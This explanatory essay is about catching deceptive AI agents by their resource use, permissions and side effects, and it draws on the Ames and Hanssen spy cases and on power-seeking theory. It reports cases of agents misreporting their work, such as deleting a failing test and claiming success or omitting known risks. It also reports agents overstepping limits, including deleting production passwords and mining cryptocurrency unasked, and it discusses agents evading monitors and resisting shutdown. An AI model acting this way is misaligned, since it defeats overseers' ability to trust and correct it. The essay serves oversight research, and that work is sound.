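# Detecting deceptive AI agents by what they acquire and do rather than what they say

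## What it means to watch an agent's footprint

Watching an AI agent's footprint means looking for misconduct in records of what the agent obtains, which permissions it uses and what it changes, rather than in what it says about itself. The idea predates AI. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests while spending more than his salary could cover. The idea matters for AI because companies now give long tasks to software agents, and the people who assign the work often read little more than the agent's final summary.

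An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a cloud account. Its core is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents as little more than a language model using tools in a loop and adjusting to the results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the loop as the test of an agent, so a model that answers one question and stops does not qualify. The same work notes that chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops. Those systems do not write reports on their own work, so there is rarely a question of whether to believe them.

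### From a tool call to a change in the world

Suppose a company's server keeps failing because its database tables are missing, and an engineer asks a coding agent to repair it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case like this from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and agents.

The model cannot open a file by itself. It reaches the company's systems through ordinary software called a harness, which sends it the engineer's request and a list of the tools it may use. To edit a file, the model writes a tool call, a block of text in an agreed format that names a tool and specifies the file, the lines to replace and the new text. Nothing in the company's systems changes until the harness reads the call and makes the edit, using whatever permissions the agent's account holds.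 The harness then returns the result to the model as more text. The model writes another call, perhaps to run the tests, and the loop continues until it writes a closing message to the engineer.

In the SWE-chat case, the agent added code to create the tables at start-up and told the user that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, so the claim was wrong even though the agent had made the edit. The agent re-examined its routine only when challenged, and found that the routine threw away every batch of database commands because each batch began with a comment.

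A repair like this leaves several records. The harness can log each call, version-control software stores the edit line by line, and the identity system records which account made it. If the agent rents a machine to test the repair, the cloud provider's billing system meters its use. Engineers use the term "telemetry" for records that infrastructure makes automatically.

### Statements, reasoning traces and footprints

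An agent's statements are what it tells someone, including answers, progress reports and explanations of its own conduct. Its footprint is the record of what it acquires, which permissions it holds or uses, and what it changes. An acquisition is anything that increases what the agent can do, such as computing power, money or a password. A permission is a right to read, change or run something. Side effects are changes that the task did not require.

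Most current models also produce a third kind of evidence, the reasoning trace or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an action or an answer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, gives an example that includes all three kinds. A developer had asked an agent to update a set of software tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, and the test was gone from the file, but in its report it wrote "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick. Someone who read only the report would have thought the job complete. The file alone would have shown that a test was missing, but not whether the agent had removed it by accident. The reasoning settles that question, because the agent mentions the removal there immediately before writing the report that omits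 it.

A reasoning trace differs from a statement, although both are language, because a model working out its next step is not addressing anyone. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, a lie is something the speaker believes to be false, addressed to another person so that this person will believe it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the trace to working memory, because in the architecture behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long chain of step-by-step computation has to pass through the written text. They add that developers typically reward a reasoning model for its final answer and do not grade the trace directly, so the trace can contain things that training discourages in the answer, including a plain intention to misbehave.

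The trace is not a footprint either, because the model wrote every word of it and the words by themselves change nothing outside the conversation. It is also incomplete. Korbak and colleagues warn that a trace may contain only the innocent-looking part of the reasoning, even on hard tasks, and that a model aware of being watched might learn to write for the watcher, which would make the trace more like a statement. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which two criminals know that the FBI is tapping their phone and mention a false meeting time for its benefit. On the traditional definition they are not lying to the FBI, because they are talking to each other, but they can still deceive it. How long the trace will stay useful is an open question, and the recent signs are not encouraging. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor,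 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

It can also be hard to tell an agent's statements from its footprint. If an agent writes "all tests passed" into a log file, that is a statement, wherever the file is stored. Yang and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and filtered the output, keeping one line which reported that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then announced "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the program can print the same line alongside error messages. The line was genuine machine output, but the agent had chosen which lines to keep. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the evaluation group METR, Rein (2026)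 states the general condition that records help against an adversarial agent only if the agent cannot tamper with them.

### False, deceptive and misaligned

The terms "false", "deceptive" and "misaligned" are easy to confuse, and a method that detects one may miss the others. A statement is false when it does not match the facts. An agent is deceptive when it acts or speaks to make an overseer believe something false, even if each of its statements is true. An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that the people responsible for it did not intend and would reject.

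In the database repair, the agent gave a false assurance, but as far as anyone can tell, it wasn't trying to deceive the user. It seems to have found the flaw only when the user told it to look again, and it was pursuing the task the user had set.

People can deceive without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. An agent's report can also mislead by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent's repair to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent worked out that, with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed a password and then returned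 on another device might crash the page instead of being logged out. Its progress reports never conveyed this risk. Even if every sentence in them was true, a supervisor could have concluded from them that the repair was safe to release.

The gap extended beyond Django. Across 37 coding tasks, Xu and colleagues asked a model questions about the state of the work. It scored 52.0% when it could read only the agent's reports and 92.7% when it had the full record. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so the information was available to any supervisor who knew what to ask. The reports often mentioned the relevant event but gave too little detail to be useful. These results don't establish that the agents left things out to look good, and some philosophers would say that keeping a person ignorant is not yet deceiving them.

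*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by whether a system's signals produce false beliefs that lead to outcomes in line with the system's objectives, regardless of intention. This avoids guessing at mental states. Taken strictly, though, the definition seems to count the database agent as deceptive too, since a mistaken "fixed" can get work accepted just as well as a dishonest one. A more useful sign is whether the agent had already registered the fact its report contradicts or conceals. The agent in Zhang's example had registered it in writing.

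An agent can also overstep and be open about it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reconstructs a deployment in which an agent went from making changes inside its own project to installing software across the whole system, and then attempted operations reserved for administrators. When the researcher in charge told it to stop, it stopped and explained that it had taken the word "continue" for permission. If that explanation was sincere, the conduct was still misaligned, because the agent used means its operators rejected, but it was not deceptive. The explanation also gave little idea of the damage. A later forensic review found 107 unauthorised directories on the disk and a corrupted registry missing 17 of the agent's original skills.

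*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of overstepping. One scenario asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish, some project files and the only copy of a company's production passwords. Three of the four agent products in the paper's example deleted the passwords. The paper counts an action as overeager if the user did not authorise it, openly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive. An overseer could apply that test without knowing the agent's intentions or considering anything it says, provided someone has settled what the user authorised, which is a major condition. When the researchers removed an explicit statement of what was allowed from otherwise identical prompts, the share of runs in which the coding agent Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

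*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, uses "misaligned" differently, to mean breakdowns that developers noticed and objected to. By that measure, the overall rate of misalignment has fallen over time, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports make up a growing share of it. The definition suits a study of conversation logs, but it excludes misconduct that nobody noticed, which matters most to an overseer worried about a deceptive agent.

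### The claim, in a strong and a weak form

The argument for watching footprints is that lying takes an agent almost no effort, while using resources takes more and leaves a record. Writing that the tests passed takes about as many words when they failed as when they really did pass. Most of the effort falls on the reader. When users in the SWE-chat collection challenged an unfaithful claim, Yang and colleagues found that sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. Computation, however, has to run on a machine that somebody pays for, and a new credential has to come from a system that issues credentials. Systems that the agent did not write record both. For example, firewall alerts led the developers of an agent called ROME to cryptocurrency mining that nobody had asked for.

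Under the strong version of the claim, overseers should watch an agent's footprint instead of its statements. An overseer who never reads the agent's explanation saves effort and also can't be persuaded by it. Machine overseers can be persuaded too. Yang and colleagues point to evidence that language models judging other agents' work may rely on signals such as confident closing language.

But the strong version holds only if nearly all the misconduct worth catching shows up in what an agent acquires, touches or changes, and in some of the cases above it does not. Failing to report a risk in a Django repair, for example, involves no stolen password or unexplained bill. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. Permission records are well suited to detecting unauthorised actions, but an agent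 can make a mistake or follow an unsanctioned strategy using only steps it was allowed to take.

Under the weak version, overseers watch both an agent's statements and its footprint, and trust the footprint when the two conflict. This allows that some misaligned agents will leave no unusual footprint, and assumes only that the records are more reliable than the statements when they disagree. Even so, overseers have to check the records carefully. In another of the SWE-chat cases, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it was for the previous version of the software. The report matched that check, and the conflict appeared only in the record of which version was running.

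Neither version gives the reasoning trace a role. The trace can explain a footprint, as it did with the deleted test, but nothing outside the model confirms it. According to Taylor and colleagues, it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, alongside conventional security and network monitoring.

Choosing between such arrangements requires three terms from testing. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that a method flags. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares reports with work records, and it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that a method flags, about 2% for the same checker. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are bad, and it depends heavily on what counts as bad. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports they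 sampled from the SWE-chat collection. Zhang counted only flagrant or seriously consequential overselling, and found it in 1.8% of sessions from the same collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions.

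## How spies were caught: money, access and interrogation

Aldrich Ames is the standard example of a spy whose money exposed him after he had passed a lie detector test. That is roughly accurate, but his case is a weaker test of the two methods than it first appears, because the CIA had evidence about his money for years and did little with it, and the questioning was not very searching. The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which relies heavily on an investigation by the CIA's own Inspector General.

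### A house with no mortgage

Ames worked in the CIA division that ran operations against the Soviet Union. In April 1985, short of money during a divorce, he began selling secrets to the KGB for an initial $50,000. That June he gave it a list of Soviet citizens who were secretly working for the CIA and the FBI. Arrests followed so quickly that by the end of the year his division knew it had a serious problem, which the defection of another officer, Edward Lee Howard, could not fully explain. Ten of the sources Ames betrayed were eventually executed.

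The CIA had approved Ames's lunches with a Soviet embassy official named Chuvakhin because Ames was supposed to be cultivating him as a source. At these lunches Ames handed over documents and collected between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash. Banks had to report large cash transactions, so he usually split each payment into deposits of less than $10,000. While posted to Rome from 1986 to 1989, he carried cash to Zurich himself, and he put at least $950,000 into two Swiss accounts.

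He was much less careful about spending the money. Colleagues in Rome knew about his $5,000 monthly telephone bills. In August 1989, back in the United States, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia, and he also bought a Jaguar. The FBI later calculated that he had spent at least $1,397,300 between April 1985 and November 1993, more than four times his take-home pay of $336,164 for that period.

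Nobody at the CIA had worked out that ratio in 1989. Ames's colleagues thought he was rich and attributed it to his Colombian wife, Rosario, because he had let people believe she came from a wealthy family. When the security officer in Rome raised Ames's spending with the senior CIA officer there, that story seems to have settled the matter.

In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means. The colleague knew that Ames had had little money before Rome, that he had known about the lost sources, and that Rosario's family was not rich. An investigator from the Office of Security looked up the Arlington house and found no record of a mortgage. He also asked the Customs Service about large currency transactions, and in January 1990 the Treasury reported three, all above the limit Ames usually stayed under. He had deposited $13,000 in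 cash in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and after Rome he had exchanged Italian lira for $22,107.

The inquiry then stalled. The investigator left that month for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors sent him overseas to interview a source about a different suspected spy, and in June they sent him to Europe to assess information from East German intelligence files. In August the whole group began investigating a defector's story about an unidentified CIA officer. The search lasted more than a year, and counterintelligence officials eventually judged the story unreliable. The KGB was also planting false explanations for the arrests, and investigators had to assess each one.

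In a December 1990 memorandum, the investigator listed the house, the Jaguar and the three transactions, and asked for a new background investigation and a polygraph test. He added that the money might have had an innocent source: an inheritance from Ames's mother, who had died, help from his wife's family, or loans.

The investigator had good reason to take such explanations seriously. In 1988 he had pursued another officer in the same division after a similar tip about spending. That officer had spent far more than a CIA salary and had struggled with polygraph tests over the years, but the money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to the lost sources. The CIA still removed the officer from sensitive work when it ended. He now had a second officer with unexplained money and a supposedly rich spouse.

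But Ames's story was false, and a competent check would probably have exposed it. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable and had once donated land worth several million dollars for a sports ground. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the work on the family's finances "shoddy and ineffective". Headquarters did not ask Bogotá about Ames again for more than a year.

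### What the polygraph could and could not find

A polygraph records a person's breathing, cardiovascular activity and skin resistance while they answer questions. The examiner first talks to the subject to establish rapport, then runs the test, then discusses the results. Some questions are "relevant", such as whether the subject works for a foreign intelligence service, and others are for comparison. In theory, a false answer to a relevant question produces a stronger reaction than the comparison questions do.

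No bodily reaction is unique to lying, however, and various emotions can produce the same trace. The examiner has to work out what caused a reaction, and the obvious way is to ask the subject. So the method depends partly on the subject's own statements, even though its purpose is to avoid relying on them.

This is what happened to Ames in May 1986, a year after he began spying. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames explained that his own work involved trying to recruit others, that a recent defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that he was worried someone would try to recruit him in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who studied the charts in June 1993 concluded that nobody had resolved the reaction, and they also saw signs of deception on the question about disclosing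 classified material. But the FBI was already investigating Ames by then, and it is easier to find deception in a chart when you expect it.

Ames began his second polygraph test as a spy on 12 April 1991. Beforehand, he volunteered that his money came mainly from his mother-in-law and some lucrative investments. The examiner asked whether he was concealing any financial difficulties from the CIA, and Ames answered no without any sign of deception. The question did not address the suspicion, which was that he had too much money, and his answer may have been true. He did react to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners, so the examiner stopped the test and called him back. Four days later a different examiner saw no such reaction and passed him. The first examiner wrote in the file that he did not think Ames was a spy, but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

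The Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*, relaying a Washington Post story on a draft of the Inspector General's findings, says the examiners passed Ames in both years despite indications that he lied on key financial questions. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* describes the same draft but mentions only "some indications of deception". The Senate account is more detailed and was written with access to the Inspector General's final report. It reports reactions to questions about recruitment, disclosure and foreign contacts, but none to the financial question in 1991. The claim about financial questions is therefore probably wrong, although all three accounts agree that the examiners passed Ames despite signs of deception.

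The examiners also lacked the best evidence. According to an unclassified abstract of the CIA Inspector General's final report, they had neither the details of Ames's finances nor the results of the 1991 background investigation, in which co-workers had described his spending. Both examiners said this information could have significantly changed how they tested him. Some polygraph specialists told the Inspector General's team that the examiners had been too friendly, so Ames had no fear of detection, and that the test does not work without this fear. Ames said the KGB had given him no special training and had just told him to relax.

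He assumed that someone would eventually ask how he had paid for the house, so he prepared a notarised letter describing the money as a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked. The CIA never tried a serious interrogation, in which someone who had seen his bank records would question him about particular sums. His record shows that a spy can pass a routine screening test, but not that questioning spies is useless.

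Other cases also give reasons to distrust a passed polygraph. In the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*, former CIA counterterrorism official Vince Cannistraro said that in the mid-1980s a series of agents the United States thought it had recruited in Cuba passed their polygraphs while working for Cuban intelligence. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) discusses Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist investigated over suspected espionage. The examiner judged that Lee was not being deceptive, but Energy Department supervisors who reviewed the charts and tape could not substantiate that opinion. The case shows that trained people can disagree about the same test, but not which reading was right, since Lee was never convicted of espionage.

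After Ames passed his polygraph, members of the task force thought that the test and the background investigation together gave him "a clean bill of health". In the autumn of 1991, the investigators put the inquiry into him on hold. They had let a reassuring test result outweigh the fact that his house had no mortgage.

### Matching deposits with meetings

In 1991 the CIA and the FBI set up a joint unit, whose investigation finally caught Ames. The unit first listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases, then chose 29 of them for priority attention. Its members admitted that this choice was more art than science, and some CIA officers relied partly on "vibes". Ames was high on several members' lists because he had had access to the cases and nobody had explained where his money came from.

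The unit interviewed Ames that November, mostly about routine matters such as how paperwork moved around the office. He twice mentioned a time he had left his safe unlocked with case histories inside. He seems to have been offering an innocent explanation for the leaks, but it made the investigators more suspicious. Even this mild interview was useful, because they could compare what he chose to tell them with what they already knew.

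In the spring of 1992 the unit returned to Ames's finances and used its legal powers to request records from banks and credit card companies. By June it knew that the couple were charging as much as $20,000 to $30,000 a month to their cards, and that Ames had made foreign trips without reporting them. In August a bank reported that hundreds of thousands of dollars had gone into his accounts since 1985. The investigators eventually traced about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits, none of it from his salary. They then compared the deposits with his lunches with Chuvakhin in 1985 and 1986, and many matched.

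The match between the dates when Ames received money and the dates when he had lunch with a Soviet official was much stronger evidence than his house or Jaguar. Until then, as the CIA Inspector General pointed out, his wealth could have come from his wife's family, or from smuggling drugs or emeralds. Rich in-laws would explain a large bank balance, but not why the money kept arriving around the time of those lunches.

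The comparison also depended on records that Ames didn't control. He had stopped filing reports on the lunches, but the FBI eventually identified more than 14 meetings in just over a year, and its Washington field office had records of many that he had never reported. The bank had the financial records. An overseer of an AI agent could similarly check billing records against a separate log of what the agent was doing at the time, instead of asking the agent to account for both.

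The match didn't prove that Ames was a spy. The FBI opened an intensive investigation in 1993, with wiretaps and a tracking device in his car. In June its agents searched his office and found about 144 classified documents, most of which had nothing to do with his job. According to the CIA Inspector General, officials became certain only in September, when a search of his household rubbish turned up a note about his dealings with the Russians. In October agents found files on his home computer about payments and secret communications. They arrested him on 21 February 1994.

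It is hard to tell from this how well money works as a test for spies. Ames was the only one of the 29 whose finances the unit examined, because he was the only one already known to have unexplained wealth. Some of the other 28 may have had it too. The officer with the inherited money shows that innocent people can fail this test, but nobody measured how often they do.

### Robert Hanssen and the wrong suspect

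Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow in three separate periods between 1979 and 2001, and lasted more than twice as long as Ames. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the FBI never asked him in 25 years to take a polygraph or fill in a financial disclosure form, and it carried out only one background reinvestigation. His case therefore can't show that polygraphs or financial disclosure fail to catch spies.

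Between 1985 and 1991 the KGB paid Robert Hanssen at least $500,000 in cash. He hid some of it at home in a gym bag, which at times held up to $100,000, and deposited large sums in a savings account under his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He didn't live ostentatiously. His colleagues saw a devout father of six, not the Mercedes and jewels he gave to a stripper, so they were less likely to provide a tip about his lifestyle like the one that started the inquiry into Aldrich Ames. But anyone who looked at his bank account would have immediately asked where the money came from.

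In August 1990 Mark Wauck, Hanssen's brother-in-law and a fellow FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed them. Wauck and the supervisor later remembered the conversation differently. The FBI had no procedure that required the supervisor to pass the information on.

Hanssen also left evidence on the FBI's computers. In his last period of spying, he ran thousands of searches on its case system for sensitive material he had no need to see. He searched for his own name and address, and for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to find out whether anyone was investigating him. The system could log all this, but the FBI reviewed the logs only if someone had made an allegation. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit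 would have identified him as worth investigating. Of all the evidence in these cases, this is the most similar to the records an AI agent would leave, because a machine recorded conduct that his work didn't require.

FBI staff did notice two of his other intrusions, but Hanssen explained both away. After breaking into colleagues' computers in the early 1990s, he reported it himself and said he had done it to demonstrate weak security. Later, computer specialists found that he had tried to install password-breaking software. He told the security manager that he needed it to connect a colour printer. The FBI accepted this bad explanation despite unambiguous evidence, and he suffered no consequences.

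None of this led to his arrest. In late 2000 the FBI received information identifying him as the spy. Agents then watched him and found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a hiding place. They arrested him on 18 February 2001, after he left a package at another. The FBI then announced that it had obtained original Russian documents on the case, so the decisive evidence came from the Russian side.

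Until then the FBI had been pursuing an innocent man, the CIA officer Brian Kelley, whom the Inspector General's public summary doesn't name. The FBI had decided early on that the spy worked at the CIA. The Inspector General found its initial choice of suspect understandable given the information it had. Some of Kelley's behaviour looked ambiguous or suspicious, and the investigators believed that an objective, scientific process had produced his name. They searched at length for proof and found nothing conclusive, but they still believed he was the spy. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described him as a significant KGB spy and asked whether it could prosecute him. The report did not mention that several senior FBI managers doubted he was the right man.

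The Kelley investigation shows that judging people by conduct instead of words can go badly wrong. Kelley resembled the spy the FBI had imagined, and once he was the suspect, the FBI counted ambiguous behaviour against him. It had information suggesting that the spy might be one of its own employees, but it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of them. Even if it had, it would have struggled to draw up a list like the CIA's, whose 198 names included the right man. After the losses of 1985 and 1986, an FBI task force had tried to establish which employees had had access to the files on two of the FBI's most important Soviet sources, but poor document controls made this impossible.

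### Spies with little or no money to find

Ames was also unusually well paid. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) compiles public information on 139 Americans charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. Money was the main motive in 55.4% of the cases and ideology in 23.7%. But only 28 people are known to have received $10,000 or more, and only 11 of those received more than $100,000. Many of the amounts are estimates or unknown, so the true numbers may be higher. Even so, most of these people probably never had enough extra money for a colleague to notice.

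Many spies were caught before they could earn much. Excluding defectors, 23% of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, as were 38% of those detected from 1978 onwards. At least 16 would-be spies after 1976 telephoned the Soviet embassy or walked in. The FBI was intercepting the calls, so its agents met these people, bought what they were selling and arrested them. This is also detection by behaviour, but it involves watching a place where a seller is likely to go and requires no knowledge of the seller's finances.

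Taylor and Snow attribute much of the improvement to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which made it easier to get court approval for wiretaps and to use the results at trial. That is plausible, but the Carter administration had also decided to prosecute espionage more vigorously, and Taylor and Snow's figures can't separate the two effects. Systematic detection played little part in other discoveries. John Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI, and another man told a stranger in a bar that he planned to sell secrets, not knowing that the stranger was an off-duty policeman.

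Taylor and Snow's table gives each spy's motive, occupation and dates of espionage, but not the method of discovery, so we can't use it to work out what share of spies were discovered through money, polygraphs, informants or other means. It also covers only people who were caught and charged, so it probably overrepresents careless spies. The article contains at least one clear error, since it dates the start of Ames's spying to 1991, six years late.

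The case of Ana Montes shows how much this selection can matter. Taylor and Snow reported that ideology had almost disappeared as a motive over the previous 15 years. At that time Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, was spying for Cuba out of conviction, and the FBI did not arrest her until September 2001. Investigators who looked for unexplained wealth would have found little, and its absence would not have been evidence of her loyalty. Records of access and contact might reveal something, because a spy like Montes still has to obtain secrets and pass them on.

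The polygraph helped expose Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia. Routine CIA polygraph tests in late 1995 indicated deception, and investigators then found unexplained deposits that coincided with his foreign travel. The FBI arrested him in November 1996. The financial evidence resembled the evidence against Ames, but this time the polygraph gave investigators a reason to look for it. If the CIA had abandoned questioning after Ames, it might have taken longer to examine Nicholson's bank account.

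### Why good signals went unused

Money was most useful to investigators who already had a short list of suspects. Skip Brandon, a former senior official in the FBI's intelligence division, told the Los Angeles Times that once a list is down to 10 or 15 people and one of them "has this financial situation, it's an eye-opener". Money would be weaker evidence in a check of every employee, because far more of the people with surprising amounts of it would be innocent. In the Ames case, investigators used access to draw up the list and money to choose among the names, but they still needed the note in the rubbish to be sure.

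Investigators could have done all of this much sooner. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the information behind the August 1992 match had been available since 1986, and that by 1989 the CIA had the legal power to request Ames's bank records. Officials in the Office of Security later said they had not known about this power. The CIA Inspector General estimated that neglecting the financial inquiry alone delayed Ames's identification by at least two years.

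Part of the explanation is a shortage of staff, since one junior investigator was handling every lead about CIA employees. The agency was also reacting to earlier false alarms. James Angleton, its counterintelligence chief from 1954 to 1974, became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the CIA and suspected almost everyone who recruited Soviet sources. Some officers lost their jobs without adequate justification, and the CIA later compensated several of them. Afterward, counterintelligence had a bad reputation at the CIA, and many officers found it hard to believe that a colleague could be a spy. The FBI made a similar choice after Ames's arrest. Managers in its national security division proposed random polygraph tests, but the FBI's leadership refused, largely because it feared false positives. Hanssen, who was still working for the FBI at the time, went on to spy for another two years.

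## Whether a misaligned agent has to leave a footprint

Unexplained wealth pointed to Ames, but it would have told investigators little about Ana Montes, who spied out of conviction. AI agents raise the same problem, because an overseer who watches what agents acquire will miss a misaligned agent that doesn't need to acquire anything. The argument that such an agent will usually give itself away has four premises:

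1. More resources and access would serve most long-run aims, so a misaligned agent will try to get them.
2. The agent's assigned task does not already supply them.
3. The agent takes them from systems that keep records.
4. An overseer can tell this taking apart from what the task needed.

If all four hold, a misaligned agent has to leave an unusual footprint. Philosophers have mostly debated whether agents would seek resources at all, but for an overseer the bigger weakness is probably that an agent can do a lot of harm with the access its job already gives it.

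### Why most aims might call for resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* discusses Bostrom's example of an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi. The agent has nothing against people, but it could calculate more digits if it had more computers, and it couldn't calculate any if someone switched it off.

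Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other rule can beat. They define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

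POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from then on, including R(*s*). The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't change its current state. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

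Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After a shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Turner and colleagues then count how many reward functions favour each choice. If an agent cares about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, there are six ways to assign three different rewards to those states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the optimal policy avoids it in the other four. With 999 alternatives to shutdown, only one assignment in 1,000 would favour it. The general theorems cover environments where one choice offers copies of all the options another choice offers, with the states relabelled, and possibly more options.

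These theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would also accumulate resources, the behavior that matters most for footprints. They also assume that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, which real agents rarely do.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that the agent is optimal with a weaker one, that changing some setting of the agent can redirect it from one outcome to another. For example, a rule that picks option A when given a 1 and option B when given any number from 2 to 6 is retargetable, but a rule that always picks A isn't. For most settings, a retargetable agent ends up somewhere in the larger set of outcomes, such as those in which it survives. The result covers many more kinds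 of agent, but it is still about most possible settings, and developers don't choose settings at random.

### Useful to have and worth taking

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require too much sacrifice and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

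To test the thesis more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices those desires would favour. He finds that when there are only two options, the desires are equally likely to favour either one. When there are more options or several stages, he finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, or even towards survival. An agent that gets another choice each time it survives a round of Russian roulette might keep playing, because the safe option ends the game and leaves it fewer choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

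Gallow and Turner reach different results partly because they assume different things about what an agent can care about. In Turner's model, the agent is rewarded for the states it reaches. Gallow's agent can also care about how it reaches them, so an agent calculating pi might dislike interrupting its work to seize more computers. If desires can be about anything, it is much harder to show that most of them favour any particular means.

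But developers train AI agents to complete tasks rather than giving them random desires, and computing power and access help with many tasks. This seems to me a good reason to expect some resource-seeking, although the argument depends on facts about training and not on rationality alone. Gallow also concludes that we need empirical work on what desires future systems will have.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of convergence. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus some margin beyond them in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything will prefer the first option. Money and computing power fit this description only with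 "quite a bit of idealization", because getting them usually means giving something else up.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes terrible wants a better chance at the few good ones, so they may choose differently between the same two kinds of power. Predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome. But overseers want to catch an agent earlier, such as when it first takes a password without permission, and predictions are less reliable at that stage.

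*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) asks whether these arguments support fears that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Such disempowerment would require agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not merely find it useful. Thorstad would find money useful, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

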